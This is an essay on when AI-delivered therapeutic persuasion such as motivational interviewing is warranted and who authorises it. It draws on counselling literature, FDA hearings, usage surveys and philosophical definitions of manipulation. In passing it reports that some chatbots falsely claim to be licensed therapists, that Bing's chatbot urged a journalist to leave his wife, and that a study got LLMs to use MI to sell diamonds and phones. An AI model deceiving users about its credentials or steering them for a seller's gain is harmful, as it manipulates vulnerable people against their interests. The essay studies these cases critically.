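# When therapeutic persuasion by AI is warranted and who authorizes it

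## What influence do therapists use on purpose, and how does AI deliver it?

Therapeutic persuasion is deliberate influence on a person's motives, beliefs or behaviour for the sake of that person's health or chosen goals. Therapists, counsellors and coaches practise it routinely. AI systems now do too, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT to software built to treat depression. Good therapy aims to influence the person even when it looks like neutral conversation, with the therapist mostly listening and asking questions. A counsellor who sees a heavy drinker, for example, hopes the person will drink less and chooses words with that in mind.

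Such influence raises questions of warrant and authorization. Influence is warranted when there are good reasons for it, such as expected benefit, need and respect for the person's own judgement. It is authorized when someone with the standing to permit it does so, whether that is the person, a clinician, a parent, a regulator or a legislature. One can exist without the other. A company might discover that its homework chatbot can talk students out of binge drinking, and start using it that way without telling anyone. The reasons may be excellent, but nobody has given permission. Conversely, a regulator might clear an app, a doctor prescribe it and the patient agree to it, even though the app does no good. Both questions are hard to judge without knowing what the influence consists of.

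### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out and strengthens a person's own reasons for a particular change. It grew out of addiction treatment in the 1980s, when staff in American clinics often confronted patients and interpreted the resulting arguments as denial. The psychologist William Miller suspected that the counselling caused much of it. In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) compare a counsellor's effect on a client's motivation to a hand on a radio's volume control.

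Miller and Rollnick's reasoning starts from ambivalence. Most people who smoke or drink too much already know the case against it, but they also have reasons to carry on. A helper who sees this feels an urge to argue for change, which Miller and Rollnick call the righting reflex. The client then tends to argue against changing ("yes, but..."). Because people learn what they think partly by hearing themselves talk, someone who spends an hour defending their evening wine may leave more attached to it. In motivational interviewing (MI), the client makes the case for change instead, and the counsellor guides. Guiding sits between directing (telling people what to do) and following (simply listening).

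The work has four overlapping processes:

- **Engaging** builds a relationship in which the client is willing to talk.
- **Focusing** settles what the conversation is about, ideally a goal that both accept.
- **Evoking** draws out the client's own motives for that goal.
- **Planning** turns the motives into steps, and starts from the client's ideas about what would work.

Counsellors use the same core skills throughout: open questions, affirmations of the client's strengths, reflections (restatements of what the client said or seems to mean) and summaries. They also give advice, but ask permission first and afterwards ask what the client thinks of it.

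Motivational interviewing differs from sympathetic listening in that the counsellor chooses which of the client's statements to draw out and repeat. Counsellors listen for change talk, which is whatever the client says in favour of changing, and for sustain talk, which is whatever the client says in favour of staying the same. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, advise counsellors to shape their questions and reflections so that clients produce more change talk. A "directional" question asks for it outright, such as "What would be better if you drank less?" A directional reflection repeats only the half of a mixed statement that favours change. A double-sided reflection repeats both halves, and Lundahl and Burke suggest putting the half about change last, since clients tend to respond to whatever they heard most recently.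 The counsellor also chooses what to include in summaries, and usually ends them with the client's reasons for changing.

In the following invented exchange, Dana has told a counsellor that she drinks most of a bottle of wine each evening and has agreed to talk about it, so engaging and focusing are under way.

The counsellor begins by asking Dana, "What would be better about your evenings if you drank less?" This question is directional because Dana can hardly answer it without naming an advantage of change.

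Dana says, "I'd sleep. I wake at three most nights. But honestly, it's the only hour of the day that's mine."

The counsellor tells Dana, "It's the one hour when nobody wants anything from you, and the wine is hurting your sleep." This double-sided reflection shows Dana that the counsellor heard what the wine does for her, and it ends with her sleep so that she can respond to that.

She does take it up: "Yes. My daughter asked last week why I'm always tired. I didn't like that."

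The counsellor tells Dana, "You want to be properly awake for her." This is what practitioners call a complex reflection, a guess at something Dana means but has not said. It ties her drinking to something she values more than wine, and she can correct it if it is wrong.

"I do," says Dana. "I could probably leave it on work nights. I managed a month of that in the spring."

The counsellor now sums up: "So the wine gives you an hour of your own, and that matters. It also wakes you at three, your daughter has noticed, and you've already done a month without it on work nights. What do you think you'll do?" The counsellor mentions the appeal of drinking once, at the start, then repeats everything Dana said against it, including evidence that she can manage without it. The final question starts the planning and leaves the decision to her.

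Every reason in that summary is Dana's own, but the counsellor chose how much weight each one got. If the counsellor had first asked what she enjoys about the wine, and reflected back only the hour to herself, Dana could have argued just as sincerely for drinking it. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Resnicow and McMaster (2012) openly describe MI as more goal-driven than Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy, from which it developed, because the counsellor aims for a specific outcome, such as stopping smoking. Some practitioners therefore tell clients about their "bias" and add that the decision remains the client's.

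Motivational interviewing (MI) deliberately influences people's motives by getting them to talk themselves into a change. Lundahl and Burke say that it avoids persuasion, as writers on MI often do, but they mean that the counsellor does not argue. Whether MI ever amounts to manipulation is a separate dispute.

Motivational interviewing (MI) seems to have effects. Lundahl and Burke estimate that it improves engagement and outcomes by 10 to 15 per cent over comparison treatments, and report that clients who voice more sustain talk go on to change less. The second finding is weaker support than it looks, since people who don't intend to change will say so whatever the counsellor does. Resnicow and McMaster add that MI seems to suit people who resist change at the outset and may be counterproductive with those who are already keen.

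### Behavioural activation, CBT and coaching

Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression that schedules rewarding or meaningful activities and tracks their effect on mood. It is based on an account of how depression sustains itself, which the psychologist Peter Lewinsohn developed in the 1970s. A depressed person withdraws from work, friends and exercise. This removes most opportunities for pleasant experiences, so the person's mood sinks further and they withdraw more. The treatment tries to interrupt this cycle by changing the person's behaviour.

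The client starts by recording, hour by hour for about a week, what they did and how they felt, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a hypothetical client who used to cycle with friends and now spends his weekends in bed might record a 2 for most of Saturday and a 4 for the twenty minutes when he walked to the shop. The therapist points out the difference because the client had been sure that nothing helped.

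In activity scheduling, the therapist and client use the record to choose a few activities that used to bring pleasure or a sense of achievement, or that matter to the client for other reasons. They enter each one in a diary with a day and a time. Each activity needs to be specific enough to schedule, such as "Ring Tom at six on Thursday" rather than "See more of my friends."

Many of these activities will be too much at first, so the therapist grades the tasks into smaller steps. Instead of attempting the forty-kilometre ride, he pumps up the tyres on Tuesday and rides round the block for ten minutes on Wednesday. Each step should be small enough that he can finish it on a bad day. If he fails, the therapist takes it as a sign that the step was too big and makes the next one smaller.

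Clients find it strangest to act before their motivation returns. Depressed people commonly wait until they feel like doing something, and the feeling does not come. The therapist asks them to follow the diary instead of their mood, then rate their mood and compare it with what they had expected. The influence is more open than in MI. The therapist explains the theory, proposes the exercise and encourages the client to follow a plan they agreed to earlier, even when they don't feel like it.

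Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that works on the thoughts and behaviour that keep a problem going, and it often includes behavioural activation. A client who thinks "everyone at work despises me" writes the thought down, looks at the evidence for and against it, and perhaps tests it by inviting a colleague to lunch. CBT aims to change beliefs directly. According to Resnicow and McMaster, counsellors who use motivational interviewing (MI) generally don't, and at most help the client notice where actions and ideals conflict. In practice therapists mix the methods. Lundahl and Burke liken MI to the mortar between the bricks of other treatments, because it helps a client want to do the work of therapy, much of which comes from CBT.

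Coaches use many of the same techniques as therapists, but for different ends. A therapist treats distress or a disorder, while a coach typically works with someone who is not seeking treatment but wants to change jobs, run a team better or keep up an exercise habit. In the United States a therapist needs a graduate degree, supervised practice and a state licence, which a board can take away, but anyone may work as a coach. Private bodies such as the International Coaching Federation offer training standards and credentials, but a coach can ignore them and stay in business. A company that calls its AI product a coach can therefore use a therapist's methods while claiming a much less regulated role.

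### Four routes to the user

These techniques consist largely of talk and record-keeping, which software handles easily. Older therapy apps led users through prewritten replies. Generative systems compose each reply afresh, so a developer can instruct one to ask open questions, reflect the answers and end its summaries on change talk. The developer can also have it send reminders and ask for mood ratings at set times. People encounter these systems in four ways.

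Most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose chatbots. Nobody prescribes these or sells them as treatment, and a user may come for help with a spreadsheet and then start talking about a divorce. The chatbot may offer a breathing exercise or challenge a gloomy thought because its training text contained a lot of such advice, or because the user asked it to act as a therapist.

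Wellness apps are built for emotional support. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, 2025), a review of 101 articles, reports that two early examples, Woebot and Wysa, modelled their responses on treatments such as CBT. A psychologist from Slingshot AI described a newer app, the company's Ash, to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The psychologist said Ash was for help with stress and relationships, and that the company repeatedly warns users that it cannot diagnose. At the same meeting, recorded in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association objected that companies market products as one thing while people use them as mental health tools.

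Digital therapeutics are prescribed software that openly claims to treat a condition, and regulators assess them as medical devices. The FDA has authorized some that don't use AI, for use alongside ordinary care. By November 2025, it had also authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices of all kinds, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. Systems that might fill this gap, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, were still in research at that time. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, told the FDA's advisers that models trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts had given unsafe or ineffective responses. After those failures, his team had experts write the training conversations by hand, based on CBT principles.

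The last route keeps a clinician involved. In the service that Gray Sky AI described to the same committee, users talk to the software, and a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. The amount of supervision depends on staffing. A committee member asked what would stop a company from hiring one counsellor for a vast number of users, and the firm's chief executive answered that regulation would have to require enough counsellors.

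### How many people use it

Estimates of how many adults use AI for mental health or emotional support vary widely. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16 per cent had asked an AI tool for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28 per cent of those under 30 and 30 per cent of the uninsured. The Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports somewhat lower use in a February survey about emotional support or advice, from 20 per cent of adults under 30 to 2 per cent of those aged 65 and over. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* gives the highest figure, from a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 54 per cent used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental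 health needs.

Much of the spread in these estimates probably comes from the wording, since "stress" covers far more than "mental health advice", and some from whom the researchers counted. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of people who already use generative AI, and almost half of users in severe distress, used it for that purpose. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that a third of the 2,000 people surveyed by the British government's AI Security Institute had used AI for "emotional purposes" in the past year. For American adults as a whole, between one in ten and one in six is the safer estimate.

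Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice is growing quickly. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2 per cent had asked a chatbot for such advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million young Americans. A similar survey a year earlier had found 13.1 per cent, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of the users in the 2025 survey, more than 90 per cent called the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63 per cent had told nobody about it.

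Some of these people have other help available. In the study by McBain and colleagues, people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot than those who had not. Still, only 42 per cent of the mental health users in KFF's poll followed up with a professional. Despite heavy use, confidence is limited. In a June 2026 survey (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*), 41 per cent of adults under 30 thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who turn to them for depression, while only 23 per cent thought the reverse. None of these surveys measured how often chatbots used techniques a therapist would recognize as MI or behavioural activation.

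### What changes when the counsellor is software

A therapist might see Dana for an hour on Tuesday afternoons, but a chatbot is available at ten in the evening, when the bottle is open, and at three in the morning, when she wakes. This is an advantage for behavioural activation, where the hard moment comes when a walk is scheduled and the client is in bed. Constant availability also removes the gaps in which people try things alone or ring a friend. Rahsepar Meadi's review found repeated worries about dependence and isolation, along with proposals for daily limits and prompts towards offline activity. It also includes the argument that software, unlike a therapist, never tires or burns out.

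A counsellor who leans a little too hard towards abstinence affects a few dozen clients, and the next counsellor may lean the other way. A developer who writes the same bias into a chatbot's instructions applies it to everyone who uses the product.

Memory adds to a chatbot's influence. Several general-purpose chatbots can now carry details from one conversation to the next, including from conversations unrelated to health. A reflection that draws on months of a person's remarks can be more accurate than a stranger's guess and harder to dismiss. Therapists keep notes too, but they have a professional duty of confidentiality, and they forget a good deal.

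The software also holds no licence. A client harmed by a therapist can complain to a board that can end that therapist's career. No comparable sanction exists for a chatbot, so responsibility has to fall on a company or a supervising clinician, if it falls on anyone. Some users may not realize that the chatbot is unlicensed. Two academics, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the FDA's advisers that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

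Finally, a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave between 39 and 52 per cent fewer undesired answers in mental health conversations. That change was an improvement, but a company can also make a chatbot worse just as quickly, without meaning to. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre in Washington, told the same FDA meeting that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. These changes also complicate consent. Someone who agreed in March to talk through their drinking with one version of a chatbot may by June be talking to another, which asks different questions and steers towards a different end, without having been asked whether they still agree.

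## When does therapeutic influence become manipulation?

Dana's counsellor repeated her reasons for drinking less but only once mentioned her reason for drinking. If that was manipulation, it calls into question whether Dana authorized the influence as well as whether it was warranted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so anything Dana agreed to as a result might not count as permission. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide for themselves, but ethicists agree much less about which kinds of influence do this.

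William Miller, who developed motivational interviewing (MI), addressed the charge that MI is manipulative in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994). He observed that the word "manipulative" both describes and condemns. People who apply it to MI may be describing three things: it changes behaviour, it does so in people who never asked to change, and it may work through processes that are not immediately apparent. None of these is enough to condemn it. Driving instructors change behaviour, doctors bring up smoking with patients who came about a sore knee, and a calm voice soothes frightened patients who never notice it.

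Miller's paper drew two replies in the same journal. Seager, in *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts* (1995), found the defence persuasive, at least against the pejorative sense of the word. Withers, in *Motivational interviewing: A special ethical dilemma?* (1995), asked whether MI raises any ethical problem that other psychological treatments don't. Withers also suggested judging a therapist's goals separately from the means, which are what most definitions of manipulation concern.

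### Four tests

Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* calls an action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Motivational interviewing does fairly well by this test. Dana spent the conversation thinking aloud about her own evenings, which is more deliberation than a lecture on liver disease would have prompted. The advice to end a double-sided reflection on the half about change does less well, because the order of two clauses is not a reason to drink less.

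Another test is whether the influence is hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's decision-making power. MI does worse on this test. Dana can probably tell that the counsellor would like her to drink less, but not that the counsellor is sorting her sentences into two kinds and repeating one kind more often. The counsellor could explain this, and the method might well still work, since the reasons would still be hers. Openness does not rule out manipulation, though. Most people would call it manipulative to sulk openly until a partner gives in.

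The political theorist Martin Wilkinson defines manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes a person's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decision-making powers", a test that does not depend on secrecy. *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) uses this definition. Selective reinforcement could meet it by leading a person to overlook good reasons, such as Dana's hour to herself. If she goes home having half forgotten that the wine was her only time alone, she has decided with fewer of her reasons in mind than when she arrived.

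Miller and Rollnick (2009) answer this worry in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* by arguing that ambivalent people are stuck because the pros and cons cancel each other out, so a counsellor who gives both sides equal time leaves them stuck. That is plausible for someone who has argued with herself about her drinking for years, but less so for a patient who heard about a treatment this morning and has not yet thought of the objections.

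Wilkinson does not think that all manipulation is wrong. He writes about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, and allows that people who agree to a nudge may be manipulated without having their autonomy violated. He calls manipulation "probably unethical" only when someone intends to manipulate people, uses manipulative techniques on them without their agreement, and does so for less than major benefits. Dana agreed to talk about her drinking, and the benefit could be large.

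The last test is indifference, as when people call a salesman manipulative because he doesn't care whether the customer needs the car. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposes a related but different standard. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator did not choose the method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. A counsellor who cares about Dana's interests could still fail this test. Saying "You want to be properly awake for her" shows Dana a reason she had not put into words, but mentioning her sleep last in a sentence, because clients answer the last thing they hear, gives her no further reason to consider.

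MI as a whole is hard to classify as manipulation under any of these tests, but some of its techniques come close. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) warn in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice, that a clumsy practitioner can put pressure on a client's reasoning without either of them noticing, for example by always arranging double-sided reflections in the same order. The tests themselves deserve some caution because, as Jongepier and Klenk point out in *Online manipulation*, definitions of manipulation may rest on the intuitions of philosophers from rich Western countries, which others may not share.

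### The defence: MI needs something to work with

Miller and Rollnick's main defence is that MI cannot be used against the client. They write that MI cannot create motivation to change in someone who has none. In their textbook they add that MI can work only if the change is "in some way consistent" with what the client already wants or cares about. A counsellor who tried to talk Dana into giving up cycling would fail, because she would give no reasons for the counsellor to repeat.

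A failed trial described by Miller and Rollnick offers some evidence that clients can push back when a counsellor moves too fast. The treatment manual required counsellors to end a single session by drawing up a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. This went well for about two-thirds of the clients, who as a group abstained almost completely from drugs over the following year. The other third had been warming to the idea of change, but their expressed commitment dropped to zero just as the planning began. They went on using drugs often, although half as often as before. But these counsellors were pressing openly for a plan, and people may find it harder to resist a counsellor who quietly chooses which of the client's statements to repeat.

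Miller and Rollnick also say that the change must be in the client's own interest, and they consider it unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or recruit research participants. After a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it understand how to motivate customers to buy, they replied in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that practitioners must never use the method to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider.

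The warning against using MI to sell diamonds weakens the defence, because it would be unnecessary if MI worked only where it was harmless. A skilled interviewer could ask a hesitant customer what his wife means to him, reflect the answer back, and end the summary with their anniversary. Buying the ring would be "in some way consistent" with his values, as nearly any purchase is consistent with something the buyer cares about, but it could still leave him with a debt he had been right to worry about.

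### Black and Forsberg's objection

Black and Forsberg turn doubts like this into an argument about what could make MI permissible. It depends on two claims.

Some critics of motivational interviewing (MI) find it implausible that MI works only when the goal matches something the client already values. They argue that selectively reinforcing any of a client's remarks may influence behaviour, even if those remarks have little to do with the client's deeper values. Later research supports part of this. *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025) cites correlational, sequential and experimental studies in which counsellors shifted the balance between clients' change talk and sustain talk, and that balance predicted what clients later did. Miller is a co-author, so both sides of the dispute accept that counsellors can shift this balance. It is still unknown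 whether counsellors ever move people against their own values.

The other claim concerns the principles that are supposed to keep MI honest. Its founders describe a "spirit" that includes respect for the client's autonomy and compassion, meaning a commitment to the client's welfare. Black and Forsberg argue that neither tells a counsellor which goals are acceptable:

- **Respect for autonomy** permits too much. A bookmaker could use MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to place bets with a chance of huge gains and a high risk of serious losses. The gambler wants the thrill, so the bookmaker is respecting his wishes, but few people would be comfortable with it. Respect for autonomy also rules out too much, since some things are good for people who don't want them.
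- **Compassion** would stop the bookmaker, who is after money, but not a well-meaning professional who is wrong. An oncologist trained in MI might sincerely believe that another cycle of chemotherapy is best for a patient and steer towards it, although much counts against it, including from the patient's own point of view.
- **The two together** can conflict. Suppose the oncologist is right about the chemotherapy, but the patient has thought about it and refuses. Compassion favours using MI to get a yes and respect for autonomy forbids it. The spirit of MI does not say which should win.

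Black and Forsberg conclude that whether a clinician may steer a client depends on facts outside the method used, including the expected benefit to the client or others, how far the conversation is likely to respect the client's autonomy, and the social and institutional setting. For example, they think a clinician may steer people towards PrEP, a daily drug that prevents HIV infection, because it clearly benefits most of those who take it. But they think this is justified only if there are accessible sexual health services and public education, since wide use of PrEP may lead other people to take more risks. The same conversation could therefore be justified in one city but not in another that lacks these services and education.

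Black and Forsberg also say that individual practitioners and institutions should not have to settle these questions alone, and that everyone involved should accept some risk of manipulation and discuss openly when the benefits justify it. This position is closer than it first appears to that of MI's founder, Miller, who told critics in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited* (1995) that it is difficult to judge a method ethically apart from its goals and contexts. They still disagree about whether MI contains a safeguard of its own. Black and Forsberg have the stronger argument on this point, because the bookmaker and the jeweller can both appeal to something the client values.

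A defender of motivational interviewing (MI) might point out that it often fails even in skilled hands, as one would expect if clients could not be moved against their will. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, accept this as some evidence for the defence, but reply that even if some people were not manipulated, others may have been, since a confidence trickster also fails with most people. They add that it is hard to tell whether a particular client was manipulated without knowing what that client valued before the conversation, which counsellors seldom know.

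### Compared with what?

Dana will be influenced whatever her counsellor does. If the counsellor says nothing, habit, advertising and the people she drinks with will continue to influence her. If her doctor brings up her drinking without being trained to do so, she will probably get a telling-off. Black and Forsberg grant that motivational interviewing (MI) may be ethically preferable to the alternatives, including usual treatment, leaving the approach to each practitioner's discretion, and doing nothing.

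Ordinary professional conversation can be pushy. Gates and colleagues describe a Belgian study of farm visits in which vets used persuasion in 73 per cent of the scored visits and asked two closed questions for every open one. Carl Rogers rejected the idea of reinforcing some of a client's statements over others, but Miller and Rollnick mention findings, published by his student Truax in 1966, suggesting that he did so himself.

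Black and Helgason apply the comparison to dying patients who are unsure whether to tell their families. They think that a counsellor should, other things being equal, avoid favouring either answer, which is known as equipoise. But they consider neutrality harder than steering the patient towards an answer. A counsellor who promises neutrality and then accidentally favours one answer has violated the patient's autonomy in another way. It may therefore be better to steer openly, provided the counsellor explains the aim and method and the patient agrees. Even then, Black and Helgason are not certain that consent makes any manipulation permissible.

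The comparison gives a good reason to prefer MI to nagging, but it does not show that MI is free of manipulation. It also depends on which alternatives are available. Years of extra training may not be an option for a busy hospital counsellor, but a software company can write instructions for a neutral version and a steering version of the same product and test whether each behaves as intended. Difficulty alone would not justify selling only the steering version.

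### When the counsellor is software

Three features of AI might strengthen the case against using it for therapeutic persuasion: it can adapt to each user, reaches enormous numbers of people, and may have no sincere concern for any of them.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) makes a strong version of the case about personalisation. Manipulators have always relied on what they know about a person, often in relationships of trust such as that between therapist and client. According to Krook, chatbots can learn about users in real time, better than a human could, and mirror their emotional state. Giving a chatbot a name, a face and a sociable manner makes people trust it more. Krook worries most about slow influence, in which conversations that each seem trivial shift a person's mood and choices over months. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help, because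 some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust. Dana also could not learn from such a label which of her sentences the software is selecting, or why.

However, personal knowledge can also make influence more respectful. A chatbot with a record of what Dana said she cared about in January is better placed than a stranger to notice that a proposed goal doesn't fit her values. That would partly solve Black and Helgason's problem of not knowing a client's values in advance. But a bookmaker's chatbot could use the same kind of record to choose which of a gambler's hopes to bring up. Personalisation makes both good and bad uses of the technique more effective, so the goal matters more.

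Scale does not make any one conversation more manipulative, but it does make it harder to defend letting one company choose the direction of influence. Suppose, for illustration, that motivational interviewing moves one client in 200 to a decision that goes against their own values. A counsellor with 50 new clients a year would do this about once every four years. A chatbot with a million users would do it to 5,000 people, probably all in the same direction. The benefits would grow as well, so scale does not by itself make the influence unjustified.

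Concern for the client is central to motivational interviewing (MI). Miller and Rollnick compare using its techniques without its spirit to the words of a song without the music, and Gates and colleagues warn that MI practised this way can become a sophisticated form of manipulation. If software cannot feel compassion, then on this view any MI it delivers lacks its main safeguard. An early experiment suggests that models can also learn the technique without its ethical limits. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) asked five models to use MI to sell products. The newest, GPT-4o, had scored 95 per cent on a test of MI knowledge. All five complied with requests to sell neutral products such as diamonds and phones, though they usually refused when the product was alcohol or tobacco. Prompting the models to reflect first on the purpose and ethical uses of MI improved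 their answers, and newer models have long since replaced them.

Under some philosophers' definitions of manipulation, it makes no moral difference whether the influence comes from a human or a machine. Sunstein asks whether the influence engages the person's capacity to deliberate, and Klenk asks whether someone chose the method for its potential to reveal reasons. By either standard, the same reflection, selected on the same grounds, is equally manipulative or innocent whether Dana hears it from a phone or a counsellor. Black and Forsberg's argument supports the same conclusion. They conclude that people can be compassionate whether their goals are good or bad, as the kindly oncologist shows, so a system without compassion lacks something that was never a sufficient safeguard.

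Wilkinson's definition requires intentional conduct, so if chatbots have no intentions they cannot manipulate anyone, although a developer who designs one to steer people can. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Krook treats this as manipulation. Presumably nobody at Microsoft intended it, so Wilkinson's definition would not cover it. Klenk's might, because nobody had taken care to ensure that the chatbot would influence Roose by showing him reasons. For AI, a standard based on care is more useful than one based on intent, because much of the harm will be unintended. EU law has its own definition of manipulative AI, which also depends on the harm caused.

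But these definitions leave out a practical use of sincere concern. A counsellor who cares about Dana may notice that she looks worse each week and drop the goal, even if the manual says to continue. A developer has to foresee that situation and build in a response.

Software makes one part of the dispute easier to settle, because a chatbot can follow the same instructions with thousands of people, whereas human counsellors vary too much for a clean experiment. Researchers could pick a low-stakes decision, such as whether to take up swimming or running, and record what each volunteer cares about. A chatbot using MI would then steer a randomly chosen half towards one option and the rest towards the other. If people mostly resisted when the option clashed with their stated values, Miller and Rollnick's defence would look much stronger. If they followed the chatbot regardless of their values,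 Black and Forsberg would be right about the mechanism.

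## Who should choose the goal, and what if treatment changes what a person wants?

Motivational interviewing (MI) can serve good or bad goals, so somebody has to choose the goal on other grounds. A counsellor makes part of that choice early, by deciding whether to favour a particular outcome.

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, distinguishes equipoise, or deliberate neutrality about a client's decision, from equanimity, the calm, unpushy manner he wants from counsellors in every conversation. Dana's counsellor showed equanimity by leaving the decision to her, but not equipoise, since the questions and summaries leaned towards drinking less. A counsellor can only be neutral about a particular change, so the choice of whether to be neutral comes up during focusing, once a possible goal has been identified. Miller urges counsellors to make this choice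 consciously, because otherwise they may influence the client's decision without noticing.

### Six clients and a waitress

Miller describes six clients. One is deciding whether to have children, and Miller thinks a counsellor should not try to influence the decision. He is "a little more swayed" towards steering a teenager who is considering whether to use condoms. He is clear that he would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. He is also inclined to steer a drunk driver, who endangers other people, and feels even more urgency about a soldier who plays Russian roulette off duty. The sixth client is a sex offender who is contemplating new victims.

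The driver and the offender endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk, so the client's wishes alone can't determine the goal. The soldier and the drug user mostly endanger themselves, so the argument for steering them depends on how bad and permanent the harm could be, and on doubt about whether they are choosing freely. Having a child is also permanent, but unlike in the other cases, sensible people make different choices because they want different lives.

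Miller says he would steer the drug user particularly if he worked in an addiction treatment centre, where people would expect it. This expectation matters for authorization, because a man who walks into such a centre can guess what the staff want for him, while someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and then mentions drugs has no such reason to expect steering. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". They were answering about AI in general, though, and might feel differently about a treatment they had sought out.

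For the cases in between, Miller likes a test from his fellow MI researcher Terri Moyers. She asks counsellors to imagine a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay their salaries, and to consider whether the waitress would accept a counsellor who had no opinion about this client and didn't steer them in any direction.

The waitress test is a useful check on professional habit. Counsellors who prize neutrality can forget that it can harm people, including strangers like the waitress, who might be on the road when the drunk driver goes home. Counsellors also have to explain themselves to someone outside their profession, who will not be persuaded by a theory of non-directive therapy.

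But paying part of a counsellor's salary gives the waitress a say in how public money is spent, not in how the client should live. She may well have views on whether an unemployed client should have a fourth child, and under the test the counsellor should then steer the client, though this is the case where Miller is surest that counsellors should not. In 1970, many American taxpayers would have wanted a counsellor to steer a gay man towards marrying a woman. The test works when the waitress objects to a danger but not when she objects to a way of life, and it provides no way to distinguish the two. It is also unclear who would take her place for a commercial chatbot, which may be funded by subscribers, advertisers or investors.

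*Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* (Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues, 2022) offers a better rule for medical decisions. It would let counsellors persuade when good evidence shows that a test can lead to treatment or monitoring that benefits the patient or relatives, as with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. It recommends equipoise, or neutrality, when the benefit depends on what the patient values, as with Huntington's disease, where testing cannot change the course of the illness. In grey areas, the counsellor should generally stay neutral. This rule depends on evidence instead of public approval, and it protects the client when the evidence is thin. But it still gives health special weight. Drinking less would almost certainly benefit Dana medically, but only she can judge how much an hour to herself is worth to her.

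### How to stay neutral

For counsellors who choose equipoise, Miller recommends decisional balance, in which the client examines the advantages and disadvantages of each option with equal care. Benjamin Franklin described an early version in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley. He divided a sheet of paper into columns for and against, added reasons over three or four days, and crossed out opposing reasons of equal weight until he could see which side had more left. The modern form usually has four boxes for the pros and cons of changing and of staying the same.

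The procedure suits neutral counselling because clients can talk themselves into either side. The counsellor therefore gives both sides equal attention in questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. With Dana, the counsellor would explore her hour alone as thoroughly as her broken sleep.

When treatment aims at change, decisional balance can hinder it. In a trial by Carey and colleagues (2006) with 509 heavy-drinking students, MI reduced drinking, but MI with a decisional balance exercise did no better than the control conditions. The researchers noted that the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) ran four experiments on people pursuing their own goals. Weighing the pros and cons lowered commitment among those still deciding but raised it among those who had already decided, perhaps because they defended their choice against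 the doubts they had just listed.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017), in *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction*, randomly assigned 82 college smokers who did not intend to quit to a session of either decisional balance or health education. The decisional balance group came to see more advantages in smoking, while the health education group came to see fewer. Yet both groups smoked less, and they did not differ significantly in attempts to quit or in abstinence.

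These results complicate the idea of neutrality, because a counsellor who treats both sides equally can still influence the outcome, compared with saying nothing. Someone who arrives half-resolved to stop drinking may leave a balanced conversation less resolved. Equipoise, or fairness between the options, is still worth having when the choice depends on the client's values.

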